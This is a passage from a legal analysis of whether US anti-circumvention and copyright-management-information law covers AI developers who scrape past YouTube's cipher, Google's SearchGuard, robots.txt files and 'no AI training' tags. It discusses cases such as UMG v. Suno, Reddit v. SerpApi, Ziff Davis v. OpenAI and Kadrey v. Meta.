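Saylor cites the case as another example of an open door but describes only the parts Blizzard lost, so readers who rely on that summary would think Warden was never an access control. The full result suggests that courts will look at each part of a site or product separately. A magazine that shows its pictures to everyone and keeps its articles behind a log-in page could have an access control on the articles but not the pictures.

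Blizzard also argued that Warden was a copy control because it protected Blizzard's right against unauthorised copying. Proskauer reports that the court rejected this too. Even the looser definition in the bottom row of the grid has limits, because a measure can stop unwanted behaviour without protecting a right under copyright.

These cases don't settle whether a lock controls access to a work that is openly available elsewhere. Suppose an artist keeps a picture behind a log-in page on her own site but also posts it openly on social media. In the printer, game and drilling cases, the open route led to the same copy that the lock was supposed to guard, whereas the artist's open post is a different copy of the same work. The DVD litigation gives her weak support. The Second Circuit upheld the injunction over DeCSS even though studios had been selling films on videotape for decades, but its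 opinion doesn't discuss whether the tapes made any difference.

### Getting in with someone else's key

A person can also get past a working technological measure without circumventing it. In I.M.S. Inquiry Management Systems v. Berkshire Information Systems (2004), the defendant entered the plaintiff's website using a third party's password. The trial court held that this wasn't circumvention. According to the decision, as quoted by Saylor, the defendant had bypassed "permission to engage and move through the technological measure". The measure itself had worked normally, since the password was valid.

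Another trial court reached the same view a year later in Egilman v. Keller & Heckman. It pointed out that the definition of circumvention doesn't mention using a measure without the owner's authority, and it declined to add those words.

This is consistent with the DVD cases. Circumvention under section 1201 depends on how someone gained access, and access without permission isn't enough on its own. VidAngel was allowed to watch its discs but lost because it decrypted them in a way the studios hadn't approved. The circumvention claim against Berkshire failed because it used the normal log-in, even though it had no permission to be on the website.

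The rule could help AI developers. A scraper that signs in with a shared or borrowed account may break the site's terms or other laws, but on this reasoning it hasn't circumvented anything. The same reasoning makes it hard to argue that a stated refusal alone counts as a technical protection measure under section 1201. However, both decisions come from trial courts, so judges elsewhere don't have to follow them.

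### What "effectively" means, and whose authority counts

Courts have not read the word "effectively" to exclude protections that people can easily break. Corley's side argued at trial that CSS couldn't be effective because Johansen had got through it so easily. The judge dismissed that argument as spurious and also refused to exclude CSS for being a weak cipher. The Sixth Circuit agreed that a measure doesn't have to be impenetrable, because otherwise "the DMCA would apply only when it is not needed."

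A measure that is easy to break can therefore qualify, but not one that people can avoid without breaking it. Even if a program strips an anti-training protection from nearly every picture, that doesn't prove the protection was legally ineffective. Both definitions refer to "the ordinary course of its operation", so what the measure does when nobody is attacking it is more useful evidence. Evidence that it has little effect even then would hurt the owner's case more than evidence that it can be removed.

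Under the rules on access controls, the approved way in must have the copyright owner's authority, and the person accused of circumvention must have acted without that authority. A website operator's wishes don't automatically count, which can be a problem where a platform hosts other people's work. A password that an illustrator puts on her own portfolio clearly has the copyright owner's authority, but a platform that blocks bots from millions of pictures it doesn't own may have to show that the artists authorised the barrier.

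Courts disagree about how specific the defendant's permission has to be. The Second Circuit holds that the copyright owner must have authorised the decryption itself, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in MDY. *Disney Enterprises v. VidAngel* acknowledges that the Federal Circuit reads the requirement differently. In its leading case, Chamberlain v. Skylink (2004), which concerned garage door remote controls, the Federal Circuit was more willing to infer authority from the customer's purchase of the product. The disagreement matters less for scraped pictures, since scrapers rarely buy anything. It could matter if a company licenses an archive and removes protections from the files under a licence that doesn't mention removal.

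The definition of defeating a copy control doesn't mention the copyright owner's authority. Section 1201 doesn't prohibit the act itself, so the omission mostly affects people who make or supply tools for doing it.

### Questions to ask about any anti-training protection

1. Does the protection guard a copyrighted work, such as a particular picture or article, or something copyright leaves free, such as a style?
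2. In its ordinary operation, does it require a key, a password or some other process before anyone can get to the work?
3. Did the copyright owner authorise that process, or did a platform set it up on its own?
4. Can people readily get to the same work without encountering the protection? If only part of the work or site is open, which part did the defendant take?
5. If the protection doesn't control access, does it limit copying or another act that copyright reserves to the owner?
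6. Did the defendant defeat the measure, or go through it in the normal way with a valid key? Was there any measure to defeat, or only a request?
7. Did the owner permit that particular act, beyond permitting people to view the work?
8. Did the defendant only strip the protection, or also make or supply a tool for doing so?

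## Is scraping past YouTube's or Google's technical barriers circumvention?

US trial judges have mostly said scraping past these barriers could be circumvention. Nearly all these rulings come from the start of a lawsuit, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether they would be a violation. A plaintiff who wins at this stage still has to prove the facts later.

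The rulings concern YouTube's scrambling of the addresses of its video files and Google's tests for bots on its search pages. Both companies let people see the content for free, as an illustrator does when she posts her work online, so the cases test whether anti-circumvention law can cover a technical barrier on a work that is open to the public.

### How YouTube's rolling cipher works

Saylor describes YouTube's system as alleged by the record companies suing Suno. YouTube gives each video two addresses. Viewers see the page address, which opens a page with a video player. The file address, which viewers don't see, leads to the file that the player plays. YouTube encrypts the file address with a "rolling cipher", an algorithm that changes periodically. Open-source programs such as YT-DLP can still download the file, a practice called stream ripping. Suno acknowledged in May 2025 that it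 had downloaded audio from YouTube with such programs, so the argument in its case is mostly about the law and how the software works.

Suno argues that the cipher controls only copying, so bypassing it was lawful and Suno has to defend only the copying itself. The record companies argue that the cipher controls access, which would make bypassing it a violation in its own right.

The case for "copying only" is that anyone with a web browser can watch YouTube without a password. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade group, responds by distinguishing a performance from a file. According to Van der Sar (2025), in *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*, the RIAA argues that YouTube gives the public access to the stream but uses the cipher to restrict access to the "work" itself, by which it means the fixed digital file.

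That distinction seems strained. Someone who listens to a whole song has had access to it, whether or not they end up with a file. The comparison with DVDs helps the record companies more. If YouTube's player has to unscramble the file address before it can play anything, every viewer goes through the cipher, and the player works like a licensed DVD player. If the player gets the file some other way, the cipher is more like the lock in *Lexmark*, on the back door of a house whose front door is open.

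A lot therefore depends on what YouTube's player does, but YouTube, which is best placed to explain it, has stayed out of the main appeal on the subject. Yout's lawyer complained in that appeal that nobody knows what YouTube intended with these measures "because YouTube isn't here". The RIAA replies that the engineers' intentions are irrelevant. Its position fits the statute better, because section 1201 refers to how a measure ordinarily operates.

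### What judges have decided about YouTube

That appeal comes from Yout v. RIAA. Yout, which runs a stream-ripping website, sued the RIAA in 2020 after the group's takedown notices led Google to remove many of Yout's links from its search results. Yout asked a federal court in Connecticut to declare that its service doesn't break the anti-circumvention rules. In 2022 the court found that Yout had failed to show this, and Yout appealed to the Second Circuit.

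The appeal was still undecided in spring 2026, according to TorrentFreak's *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Helps Its Case; RIAA Disagrees*. By then the two sides were arguing about whether a new Supreme Court ruling on internet providers' liability affected the case. The RIAA also argues that Yout meets every condition of the ban on circumvention tools, and points out that the site took its name from the first four letters of YouTube's. Suno and another AI music generator, Udio, have filed a brief urging the judges to treat access controls and copy controls separately. Both companies have an interest in the outcome because a Second Circuit ruling would bind trial judges in New York, where several of the AI cases are pending.

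In January 2026 a federal court in California let a circumvention claim go ahead in Cordova v. Huneault, a dispute between YouTubers over ripped clips. Rulings in AI cases followed, including one in April on a suit by Sony Music and other labels against Udio. The labels accuse Udio of training on millions of recordings, many of them ripped from YouTube. Udio moved to dismiss the circumvention claim, arguing that YouTube's cipher controls copying rather than access. The trial judge, Hellerstein (2026), denied the motion in *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. He found it plausible that YouTube regulates access to its content, but he didn't classify the cipher because the labels hadn't explained in their complaint how it works in enough detail. Udio can raise the argument again once there is evidence.

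Saylor's August order in UMG v. Suno contains much more reasoning. Its immediate effect is only to let the record companies add a circumvention claim to their existing lawsuit, but Saylor addresses Suno's main arguments one by one.

Suno first argued that YouTube is free. Saylor answered that what matters is whether viewers ordinarily go through an authorised process, not whether they pay. On Suno's reasoning, he wrote, encryption on DVDs would stop being an access control if the studios gave away a licensed player with every disc. He thought it reasonable to infer that YouTube's player has to decrypt the file address, though the record companies hadn't said so explicitly.

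Suno also relied on *Lexmark*, but that precedent applies only if a second route to the work avoids the measure. Nobody had suggested a ready way to reach these recordings other than through YouTube's player. This answers Suno's argument only if the player does go through the cipher, which will also need evidence.

Suno could still win on the last issue even if the cipher is an access control. Saylor noted that nobody had yet established how YT-DLP and similar tools work. They might bypass the cipher, which would be circumvention, or use a key that YouTube issues. Using that key would look more like logging in with a borrowed password, which trial courts have held isn't circumvention. He also allowed for a grey area in between. If this view holds, two companies that download the same songs could get different rulings because their software obtains the file address differently.

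In November 2026 another New York judge refused to dismiss a proposed class action accusing Runway AI of scraping users' YouTube videos to train its AI system, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. Apple faces a similar suit in California over millions of videos. Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA* reports that Apple argues the creators sued under the wrong part of the law, presumably the same argument about access and copying.

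The AI companies have mostly failed to get these claims dismissed early, but that doesn't mean they will lose. Both Hellerstein and Saylor said they needed more facts to classify the cipher. The cases may never reach trial, because Suno and Udio have already settled with several major labels and signed licensing deals with them.

### Google's SearchGuard and two opposite results

Google launched SearchGuard in January 2025 to stop bots from collecting its search results. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* explains how it works, based on Google's own account. When a search comes from a source Google doesn't recognise, SearchGuard sends a "challenge", JavaScript code that requests particular information about the browser and its user. An ordinary person's browser runs the code and returns the information without the person noticing. A program that sends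 searches in bulk usually can't do this, so it gets no results. SearchGuard also uses CAPTCHAs.

SerpApi sells Google's search results to other businesses. Google alleges that SearchGuard blocked SerpApi at first, but that SerpApi soon got around it by disguising its automated searches as human ones and by passing the proof of a solved challenge to browsers that had never solved one.

Reddit has also sued over the scraping of Google's search results. It licenses its users' posts to Google, which shows extracts from them in those results. Reddit says that scrapers went to Google for the posts because it turns them away from its own site. Reddit (2025) alleged that SerpApi and two other scraping companies had collected almost three billion pages of results containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025. It also sued Perplexity, whose AI answer engine allegedly used SerpApi's service to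 look up Reddit posts. Perplexity allegedly wanted the posts for its answers rather than for training, but that difference shouldn't matter much under section 1201, which is about how someone gained access.

Google and Reddit sued separately, and two judges ruled on SearchGuard eleven days apart:

| | Google v. SerpApi | Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| **Court and date** | Northern District of California, 20 July 2026 | Southern District of New York, 31 July 2026 |
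| **Is there a copyrighted work behind SearchGuard?** | Not in many results, though some include licensed images | Plausibly, in at least some extracts from posts |
| **Did copyright owners authorise SearchGuard?** | Google gave no facts to show it | Plausibly, through Reddit's contracts |
| **Did the defendants circumvent it?** | Google alleged this adequately | Plausibly, both of them |
| **Result** | All claims dismissed, some with permission to refile | Main claims go ahead |

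The judges were closer on circumvention than the results suggest. Google lost because of what SearchGuard protects and who had approved it.

Google had described its results as compilations of public information that are "often" accompanied by a Knowledge Panel, a box that "may contain some copyrighted content". Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers took this as an admission that many results contain nothing under copyright. For those results, SearchGuard wasn't protecting a copyrighted work, so she permanently dismissed that part of the case. SerpApi's lawyers had noted that Google named the system SearchGuard, not "CopyrightGuard", to make the same point.

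The remaining part of Google's claim concerned the copyrighted images in Knowledge Panels, most of which belong to other people. An access control has to operate with the copyright owner's authority. Google said its licences to display the images implied this authority, but it did not describe their terms to the court. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed this part too, and gave Google 21 days to supply the missing facts.

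Reddit pointed to its user agreement, in which users grant it rights, and to its agreement with Google, which restricts how Google may use Reddit's content and requires protection against unauthorised access. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* explains that the New York court found this enough at the pleading stage, because owners don't have to approve SearchGuard by name as long as they have broadly authorised measures to control access. The court distinguished the California decision because Google had alleged little more there than that it had licences. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* concludes that a business should write down who may use its data, on what terms, and who has authority to protect it.

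SerpApi argued that search snippets are too short to be copyrighted. The court disagreed, saying that the rule against copyright in short phrases covers names, titles and slogans of about one to four words, and that Reddit's extracts ran to several sentences.

Both courts also held that someone who doesn't own the copyright can sue, because the statute gives a claim to "any person injured". A platform can therefore sue over other people's work, but it still has to show that the owners authorised its barrier. An art-hosting site that adds a bot check would be safer if its terms of service included the artists' agreement to the check.

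### Google tries again

Google filed a new complaint on 10 August. According to Search Engine Journal, Google described a deal, with versions going back to 2017, that requires it to take commercially reasonable steps to keep outsiders away from a partner's content. A second supplier's contract requires that third parties be unable to download the supplier's material. Google also relied on its agreement with Reddit and its own privacy policy.

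In its motion to dismiss the new complaint, SerpApi (2026) disputed all four. It objected that Google had paraphrased its contracts instead of quoting them, and that none of them mentioned bots. It argued that a duty to prevent unauthorised access could just mean keeping hackers out of Google's servers. It also argued that the ban on downloads couldn't mean what Google said, because Google would then break its contract every time someone saved an image from a results page, as Google's own lawyers had done to prepare the complaint. SerpApi added that Google hadn't shown that the people who wrote the Reddit posts had given Reddit the power to authorise anything, and that a privacy policy describes what happens to users' data, which isn't the same as a copyright owner's permission.

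SerpApi also looked into the two pictures Google had offered as examples. One, a 1921 photograph of the baseball player Babe Ruth, is in the public domain. The other showed Willie Mays in 1951, and SerpApi said its copyright would have lapsed unless someone had renewed it, which Google hadn't alleged.

These are one party's arguments. The objection about the download clause seems strong. The one about hackers is weaker, since a duty to protect content displayed on a public page could naturally cover bots. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers dismissed what remained of the suit on 9 November. Schwartz's *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026) adds that she gave Google another 21 days to amend.

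The two courts may disagree about how clearly a copyright owner has to authorise a barrier. After the July rulings, the outcomes seemed to differ only because Reddit had described its contracts well and Google had not. That explanation is less convincing now, because Google's new complaint was more like Reddit's and the court dismissed it too.

### Can a measure admit people and exclude machines?

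The most important question here for anti-training protections is whether a technical barrier can control access to content that any human can see. SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard can't. The New York court disagreed, reasoning that the content isn't freely readable because SearchGuard distinguishes between people and automated programs. The court compared it to a facial-recognition lock that opens the door of a house for residents but not for other visitors.

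If other courts follow this, an artist can have an access control without hiding her work from the public. She could let in every human visitor and still have a claim against someone who sends in a disguised bot.

Critics object that content anyone can view isn't locked. SerpApi's general counsel argued in January 2026 that the law's purpose is to stop people from pirating software and encrypted films, and that platforms shouldn't use it to close off public web pages. Mike Masnick makes a similar complaint in Techdirt's *dmca 1201* and adds that Google built its own business by scraping the web.

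The comparison with a house also has a weakness. Residents have a right to enter that strangers don't, whereas anyone, including SerpApi's employees, may open a page of Google results. A bot is only a tool they use to open pages faster. Seen this way, SearchGuard limits how quickly people can read the results and how many they can read, but not who may read them.

This argument is reasonable, but the DVD cases weigh against it, because courts there accepted that an access control can dictate how a work is accessed. SearchGuard also fits the wording of section 1201 fairly well. Human visitors whom Google doesn't recognise must also pass the challenge, though their browsers do it for them, so there is no unprotected route to Google's results. The posts are also available on Reddit's own site, but Reddit tries to keep scrapers out there too.

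Scrapers have a stronger argument from Emmerich Newspapers v. Particle Media, which a trial court decided in July 2025. Particle Media runs the news aggregator NewsBreak, and its bots stripped the paywall code from a newspaper's web pages. Van der Sar reports that the judge found no violation because the newspaper's server had sent the bot the full text of each article along with the code meant to hide it. The bot hadn't broken into anything, and had only used what it received in a way the publisher disliked. Yout says the same reasoning covers YouTube, because YouTube sends its audio and video to everyone.

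Emmerich and the Reddit ruling can both be right. SearchGuard holds back the results until the browser has answered its challenge, and a bot that fails gets nothing. In Emmerich, the newspaper's paywall only took effect after the article had arrived. On this reading, the test is whether a machine has to get past the measure before it receives the work, and it matters little that people can see the work for free. Both are trial court decisions, so another judge could reject either one.

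The SearchGuard rulings are also in some tension with the borrowed-password cases. One of SerpApi's alleged methods was to get a genuine pass from SearchGuard and share it with browsers that hadn't qualified for it, which resembles using someone else's valid password. Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless found that Google had adequately alleged circumvention, and the New York court reached the same conclusion on Reddit's allegations of proxies, false browser identities and a "ludicrous speed" feature. One possible difference is that a shared pass lets a machine skip the test, while someone with a borrowed password still goes through the normal log-in. Neither judge had to settle this on a full record.

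The court in the Reddit case also held that Perplexity could itself be liable for circumvention, and not only SerpApi as the supplier of the tool, because Perplexity allegedly set the parameters and ran the searches. An AI company that pays another company for the technology may therefore still be liable. The court dismissed Reddit's claim that SearchGuard is also a copy control. SearchGuard keeps bots away from the results but doesn't limit what anyone does with a result. If a court decides that a bot check like this isn't an access control, the owner probably can't rely on the copy-control rules instead.

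### What a violation could cost

In its original complaint, Google asked for statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, which a plaintiff can recover without proving its losses. If every download from YouTube counted as one act, a million ripped songs would come to $200 million at the lowest rate. Three billion pages of search results would come to $600 billion at the same rate, though only pages with copyrighted material could count and no court is likely to award that much. These sums help explain why AI companies care so much about whether a barrier controls access or only copying.

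A recent verdict shows how damages multiply with the number of violations. Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) includes a "major verdict" under the DMCA that might hint at what is coming in AI litigation. This is probably Post University's win over Course Hero, a homework-help website. Bloomberg Government's *College Wins $75 Million in Course Hero Copyright Verdict* (2026) reports that Course Hero published copies of the university's exams and assignments with its own name added in banners, logos and watermarks. The jury counted more than 30,000 violations, so the $75 million award works out at about $2,500 per violation.

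However, the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Judgment* (2026) awards the DMCA damages against Course Hero under section 1202, not for circumventing a technical barrier. Section 1202 protects copyright management information, the details that identify a work, its owner or its terms of use. The verdict is therefore more of a warning to someone who strips an artist's notices from her files than to someone who gets past a bot check.

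## Is ignoring or deleting an opt-out signal unlawful in the United States?

Ignoring an opt-out signal probably isn't circumvention under section 1201. A federal judge in New York held in December 2025 that a robots.txt file doesn't control access to anything. Deleting a signal is riskier for a developer, because section 1202 prohibits removing copyright management information (CMI), which includes a work's terms of use as well as its author's name. But the person suing has to prove what the developer knew and connect the deletion to a copyright infringement.

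### What a robots.txt file does

If the illustrator ran her own website, she could ask OpenAI's crawler to stay away by saving a file called robots.txt at the top level of the site with these two lines:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler, and the slash in the second means every page on the site. A crawler that follows the convention fetches this file first, looks for its own name and skips the pages listed there. The web server doesn't enforce the file, so if GPTBot requests a picture anyway, the server sends it, as it would to any visitor's browser. She also has to know which crawlers to name. An asterisk in the first line addresses all of them, including those of the search engines that help clients find her.

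### Ziff Davis v. OpenAI

Ziff Davis owns CNET, Mashable, IGN and dozens of other online publications, and most of their articles aren't behind paywalls. It sued OpenAI for allegedly scraping the sites even though their robots.txt files disallowed GPTBot. One of its claims was that this violated the ban on circumventing access controls. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, dismissed that claim on 15 December for two separate reasons.

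Stein reasoned that robots.txt isn't an access control, because a crawler doesn't need a password, a key or any other process to reach a page the file disallows. It only has to ignore the request. Stein compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn.

The other was that OpenAI hadn't circumvented anything even if the file did count. Stein held that a defendant has to take some action that "disables or voids" the measure, comparable to decrypting a file or hacking into a computer, and that disregarding an instruction isn't enough.

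Ziff Davis had already asked to file a stronger complaint, which alleged that OpenAI had publicly promoted robots.txt as a way to keep GPTBot out, that its employees then found that obeying the files hindered their work, and that the company reconfigured the bot to bypass them. It also alleged that reputable companies' crawlers obey robots.txt by default. Three days after the dismissal, in a second opinion under the same title, Stein (2025) refused permission because the new facts wouldn't change the result. Even on Ziff Davis's account, robots.txt affects a bot only if the bot's creator chooses to make it read and obey the file, so the file is still a request even if most crawlers comply.

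That reasoning seems right on the statute's wording. Like robots.txt, DVD encryption depended on manufacturers' cooperation, but a player without the keys couldn't show the film, while a crawler that never reads robots.txt gets every page. The claims over Google's SearchGuard got further on this point because Google's servers withhold search results until a browser passes a test.

The holding on circumvention is easier to challenge. The statutory verbs include "avoid" and "bypass", which could describe walking past a sign, and Stein took the narrower test from another trial court's decision. Reprogramming a bot that used to obey also looks more like an affirmative act than never reading the file. The second opinion relied only on the access-control ground and did not address circumvention.

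If the allegations are true, OpenAI invited publishers to rely on a signal and then stopped honouring it. Many people would call that unfair, but unfairness alone doesn't violate section 1201.

### A robots.txt file that did block access

Ziff Davis's best precedent was Healthcare Advocates v. Harding, Earley, Follmer & Frailey, which a federal trial court in Pennsylvania decided in 2007. The defendant was a law firm whose clients Healthcare Advocates had sued. The firm looked up old versions of the company's website on the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages. At that time, if a site's current robots.txt file barred the Archive's crawler, the Archive also blocked public access to its saved copies of the site. A fault on the Archive's servers let some of the firm's requests through.

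The court accepted that robots.txt was a technological measure in that situation. The firm still won because it had used the Wayback Machine in the ordinary way and the blocking had failed.

Stein distinguished the case because the file there would have prevented a user from viewing the archived site. The Pennsylvania court had also warned against reading its decision to mean that robots.txt always qualifies. The two rulings are fairly easy to reconcile. In Pennsylvania, the Archive's own software blocked access to pages, and robots.txt was the setting that switched the blocking on. Ziff Davis didn't allege that its servers had any such software.

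The same two lines of text can therefore be part of an access control on one computer even if they are only a request on another. This could matter for organisations that store copies of the web for others to use. If one of them blocked access to pages whose owners had disallowed a particular crawler, and a developer broke through the block, the owners would have a much better argument than Ziff Davis had. They would still have to show that the organisation blocked access with their authority.

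### Fonts that carried a permission setting

A similar dispute arose over fonts twenty years before Ziff Davis. TrueType fonts contain "embedding bits", which record whether the font's owner allows software to embed the font in a document, and whether people may then edit the document with it. Agfa Monotype and a related company, which sold such fonts, sued Adobe because Acrobat 5.0 could embed some of them in editable documents when the bits didn't permit it.

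In Agfa Monotype v. Adobe (2005), a federal trial court in Illinois ruled for Adobe. It held that the font's embedding bits were neither an effective access control nor an effective protection for the owner's rights under the looser definition for copy controls. The bits were passive settings that a program could read and then follow or ignore. They didn't encrypt or scramble the font, and a program could use it without a password or authorisation sequence.

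That second half goes further than Ziff Davis, which was only about access. The embedding bits are also closer to an illustrator's situation than robots.txt is, because they were inside the font file, much as the "Data Mining" field is inside an image file. If the field is no more of a lock than the bits were, a company doesn't violate section 1201 by reading the field and training on the picture anyway, and writing software that never checks the field wouldn't violate the rules on tools. The img2dataset setting that makes it ignore "noai" notices should be safe under section 1201 for the same reason.

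This too is one trial court's decision. A lawyer for artists could argue that the copy-control definition covers a measure that merely "limits" the exercise of a right, and that a setting most software follows does limit copying in practice. But that limit comes from the software that follows the setting, not from the setting itself.

### No general duty to respond

Section 1201(c)(3) also supports the view that ignoring a signal is not circumvention, because it spares most product makers from having to respond to any particular protection. Congress separately required analogue video recorders to respond to colorstripe, a copy-control signal, and that rule would have been unnecessary if ignoring a signal were already circumvention.

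The provision applies only to how people design products, and a court might not treat a crawler that a company runs only for itself as a "product". It also doesn't excuse circumventing an access control. If a server requires a password, a company can't defend breaking in by saying that it designed its crawler not to recognise log-in pages. The provision helps most where a measure works only if other software responds to it, as is true of every opt-out signal.

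### Other laws that might give robots.txt force

Robots.txt may still matter under other laws. Eric Goldman's blog post *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* points out that the Ziff Davis ruling interprets only section 1201. Website owners have other possible claims, including trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, here the servers) and violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against unauthorised access to computers. The Supreme Court has suggested that access under that law depends on whether technological "gates" are up or down, and it isn't settled whether robots.txt is a gate. Goldman, who thinks the circumvention claim overreached, found only 17 decisions in a legal database that mention robots.txt or robot exclusion. He predicts that scrapers will also quote the "keep off the grass" comparison in those other disputes, which seems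 likely.

In the European Union, a machine-readable opt-out can remove the legal exception that developers rely on to mine a work, so ignoring one there is a different legal question from ignoring one in the United States.

### What section 1202 protects

Section 1202 protects information attached to a work, even if the work has no technical lock. Skadden's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act Claims in AI-Training Cases* (2024) explains that Congress passed it partly because people in the late 1990s often stripped identifying details from works to save bandwidth. Developers who clean training data today often do so for a similar reason, to make files smaller and more uniform.

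CMI includes the title of a work, the names of its author and copyright owner, and the "terms and conditions for use of the work", as Barry Sookman's blog post *Generative AI litigation the GitHub and Tremblay decisions* (2024) summarises. It also includes numbers, symbols and links that refer to these details. The information must be "conveyed in connection with" copies or displays of the work.

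Two of the prohibitions matter for training data:

- **Removal**, under section 1202(b)(1). Nobody may intentionally remove or alter CMI without authority. The person must also know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that this will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" an infringement.
- **Distribution**, under section 1202(b)(3). Nobody may distribute copies of a work knowing that someone has removed its CMI without authority. The same second condition about infringement applies.

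Lawyers call these paired conditions "double scienter", from the Latin for "knowingly". Debevoise's *Journalists’ Lack of Harm Fatal to DMCA Claims Against AI Developer* (2024) reports that the Second, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits apply them. Section 1201 has no such requirement for the act of circumvention, so accidental removal carries far less legal risk under section 1202 than under section 1201.

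A proven section 1202 violation carries higher statutory damages than circumvention does, though. The damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, and the minimum equals the maximum for circumvention. The Course Hero jury awarded roughly the minimum per violation. US authors also generally have to register a work with the U.S. Copyright Office before suing for infringement, but courts have mostly not required this for section 1202 claims. That helps illustrators, who post many pictures and probably register few of them.

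### Is a "no AI training" tag CMI?

No court appears to have decided this, but an artist has a decent argument based on the wording of the statute. Among existing signals, the argument is strongest for the Data Mining field, because the field is part of the image file and is copied with it, and "Prohibited for Generative AI/ML training" reads like a term of use.

A developer could reply that "terms and conditions" means the conditions of a licence, and that someone relying on fair use doesn't need a licence. However, the statutory phrase covers use of the work in general, not just licensed use, and a flat prohibition is a common kind of term. A copyright notice is also still copyright management information (CMI) even if some uses of the work are fair.

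Other signals have a weaker connection to the copy that ends up in a dataset. Going by the statute's wording, the position is probably something like this:

| Signal | Is it CMI? | Does scraping remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Doubtful. It lists parts of a website, in a separate file | No. The file stays on the server |
| "noai" tag in a web page | Arguable. It is in the page that displays the picture | Probably not, if the scraper fetches only the image file |
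| "noai" notice in an HTTP header | Arguable. The server sends it along with the picture | Unclear. Ordinary software doesn't save headers inside the image |
| Data Mining field in the image file | Likely | Yes, if someone cleans or re-encodes the file and the field is lost |

An artist who wants protection under section 1202 should therefore put the notice inside the file, ideally next to her name. Visible text on the picture would be harder to lose but would spoil the picture for clients. If she relies on robots.txt alone, there is almost nothing for a scraper to delete.

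### Accidental deletion and knowledge

The closest appeals court decision on image metadata is the Ninth Circuit's Stevens v. CoreLogic (2018). Two photographers took pictures of houses for estate agents, who uploaded them to property listing services. CoreLogic's software resized the pictures and dropped metadata that could include the photographer's name. The photographers lost because the court required them to show that CoreLogic knew or had reason to know that infringement was likely to follow, for example from a pattern of past behaviour. The general possibility that someone might infringe a picture more easily without its metadata was not enough. The photographers also had no evidence that they had ever used the metadata to catch or prevent infringement.

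This decision protects someone who runs img2dataset with its default settings and loses the Data Mining field without thinking about it, but it is less help to a company that knows what the field is for. A photographer's name in metadata only indirectly discourages copying, whereas a developer who reads a "no AI training" notice knows that the owner objects to what the developer is about to do. A developer who then deletes the notice and trains on the picture has much more reason than CoreLogic had to expect a dispute over infringement.

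The choice of cleaning tool may also be evidence of intent. Music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics allege that the company could have used either of two programs to extract text from web pages, jusText or Newspaper, and deliberately chose Newspaper because it removed CMI more effectively. If the publishers can prove this, it would be much stronger evidence than showing that a routine step happened to remove some names. An innocent explanation is also possible, because a program that is good at removing repeated page elements will tend to remove copyright notices too.

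### Which infringement does the deletion help?

Deleting the tag is unlawful only if it helps or hides an infringement, and if training is fair use, there may be no infringement. Authors who sued Meta over its Llama language models lost on this point in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2025). They argued that Meta removed copyright management information from their books so that Llama would be less likely to reproduce it and reveal what Meta had trained on. Judge Vince Chhabria had already held, on the evidence in that case, that Meta's copying was fair use, so the removal could not have helped or hidden an infringement.

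Chhabria also thought it would be odd for Congress to protect fair users from infringement claims and then make them liable for having "removed some boilerplate". He added that, since a wilful violation of section 1202 for profit can be a crime, the authors' reading could make someone a criminal for assisting a lawful act. A New Jersey trial court had taken the opposite view in Murphy v. Millennium Radio Group (2015), partly because section 1202 doesn't say that an infringement must actually result. Chhabria answered that Meta's conduct wouldn't have been an infringement even when complete, so the issue wasn't whether an infringement had been completed.

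His reading seems better, but it doesn't make every section 1202 claim depend on whether training is fair use, because the infringement can be someone else's. Stein let Ziff Davis's removal claim go ahead because the publisher plausibly alleged that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that removing CMI could facilitate infringement by ChatGPT's users. A user who receives a copy of an article without the author's name or a copyright notice may pass it on without realising whose it is. On this theory, the publisher could win even if the training was lawful.

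An illustrator would find that argument harder to use. Removing a "no AI training" tag from her picture mostly affects the next person who wants to train on it, and if that training is fair use, the removal hasn't helped anyone infringe. She would have a stronger argument if her name and copyright notice were removed, because their absence could also mislead someone who wants to print or sell a copy.

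Bersh (2026), in a Stanford Law Review note, argues that courts have applied the intent requirement so loosely that it no longer limits the statute. Bersh proposes allowing claims over language models only when their output exactly matches the training data. The decisions in Kadrey and Stevens suggest that the requirement still limits the statute somewhat, at least in California.

### Who is harmed when a notice disappears?

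Developers have also argued that nobody can sue over CMI missing from a private training set. Under Article III of the US Constitution, federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has "standing", which requires a concrete injury. Two New York judges reached opposite conclusions about this argument within a few months.

The news organisations Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI over the removal of copyright management information, but not for infringement. Patently-O's *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024) explains that the publishers couldn't see the training sets directly, so they relied on approximations of them. They also reasoned that ChatGPT would have reproduced authors' names if OpenAI had trained it on articles that still had them. Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the suit in November 2024 for lack of standing. She thought the publishers' real complaint was that OpenAI had used their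 articles without payment, and that section 1202 wasn't designed to redress that.

In February 2025 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that another news organisation, The Intercept, did have standing. Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media Inc. v. OpenAI Inc* (2025) reports his reasoning that the right in section 1202 serves the same incentives to create as traditional copyright, so violating it causes a harm similar to those courts have long recognised.

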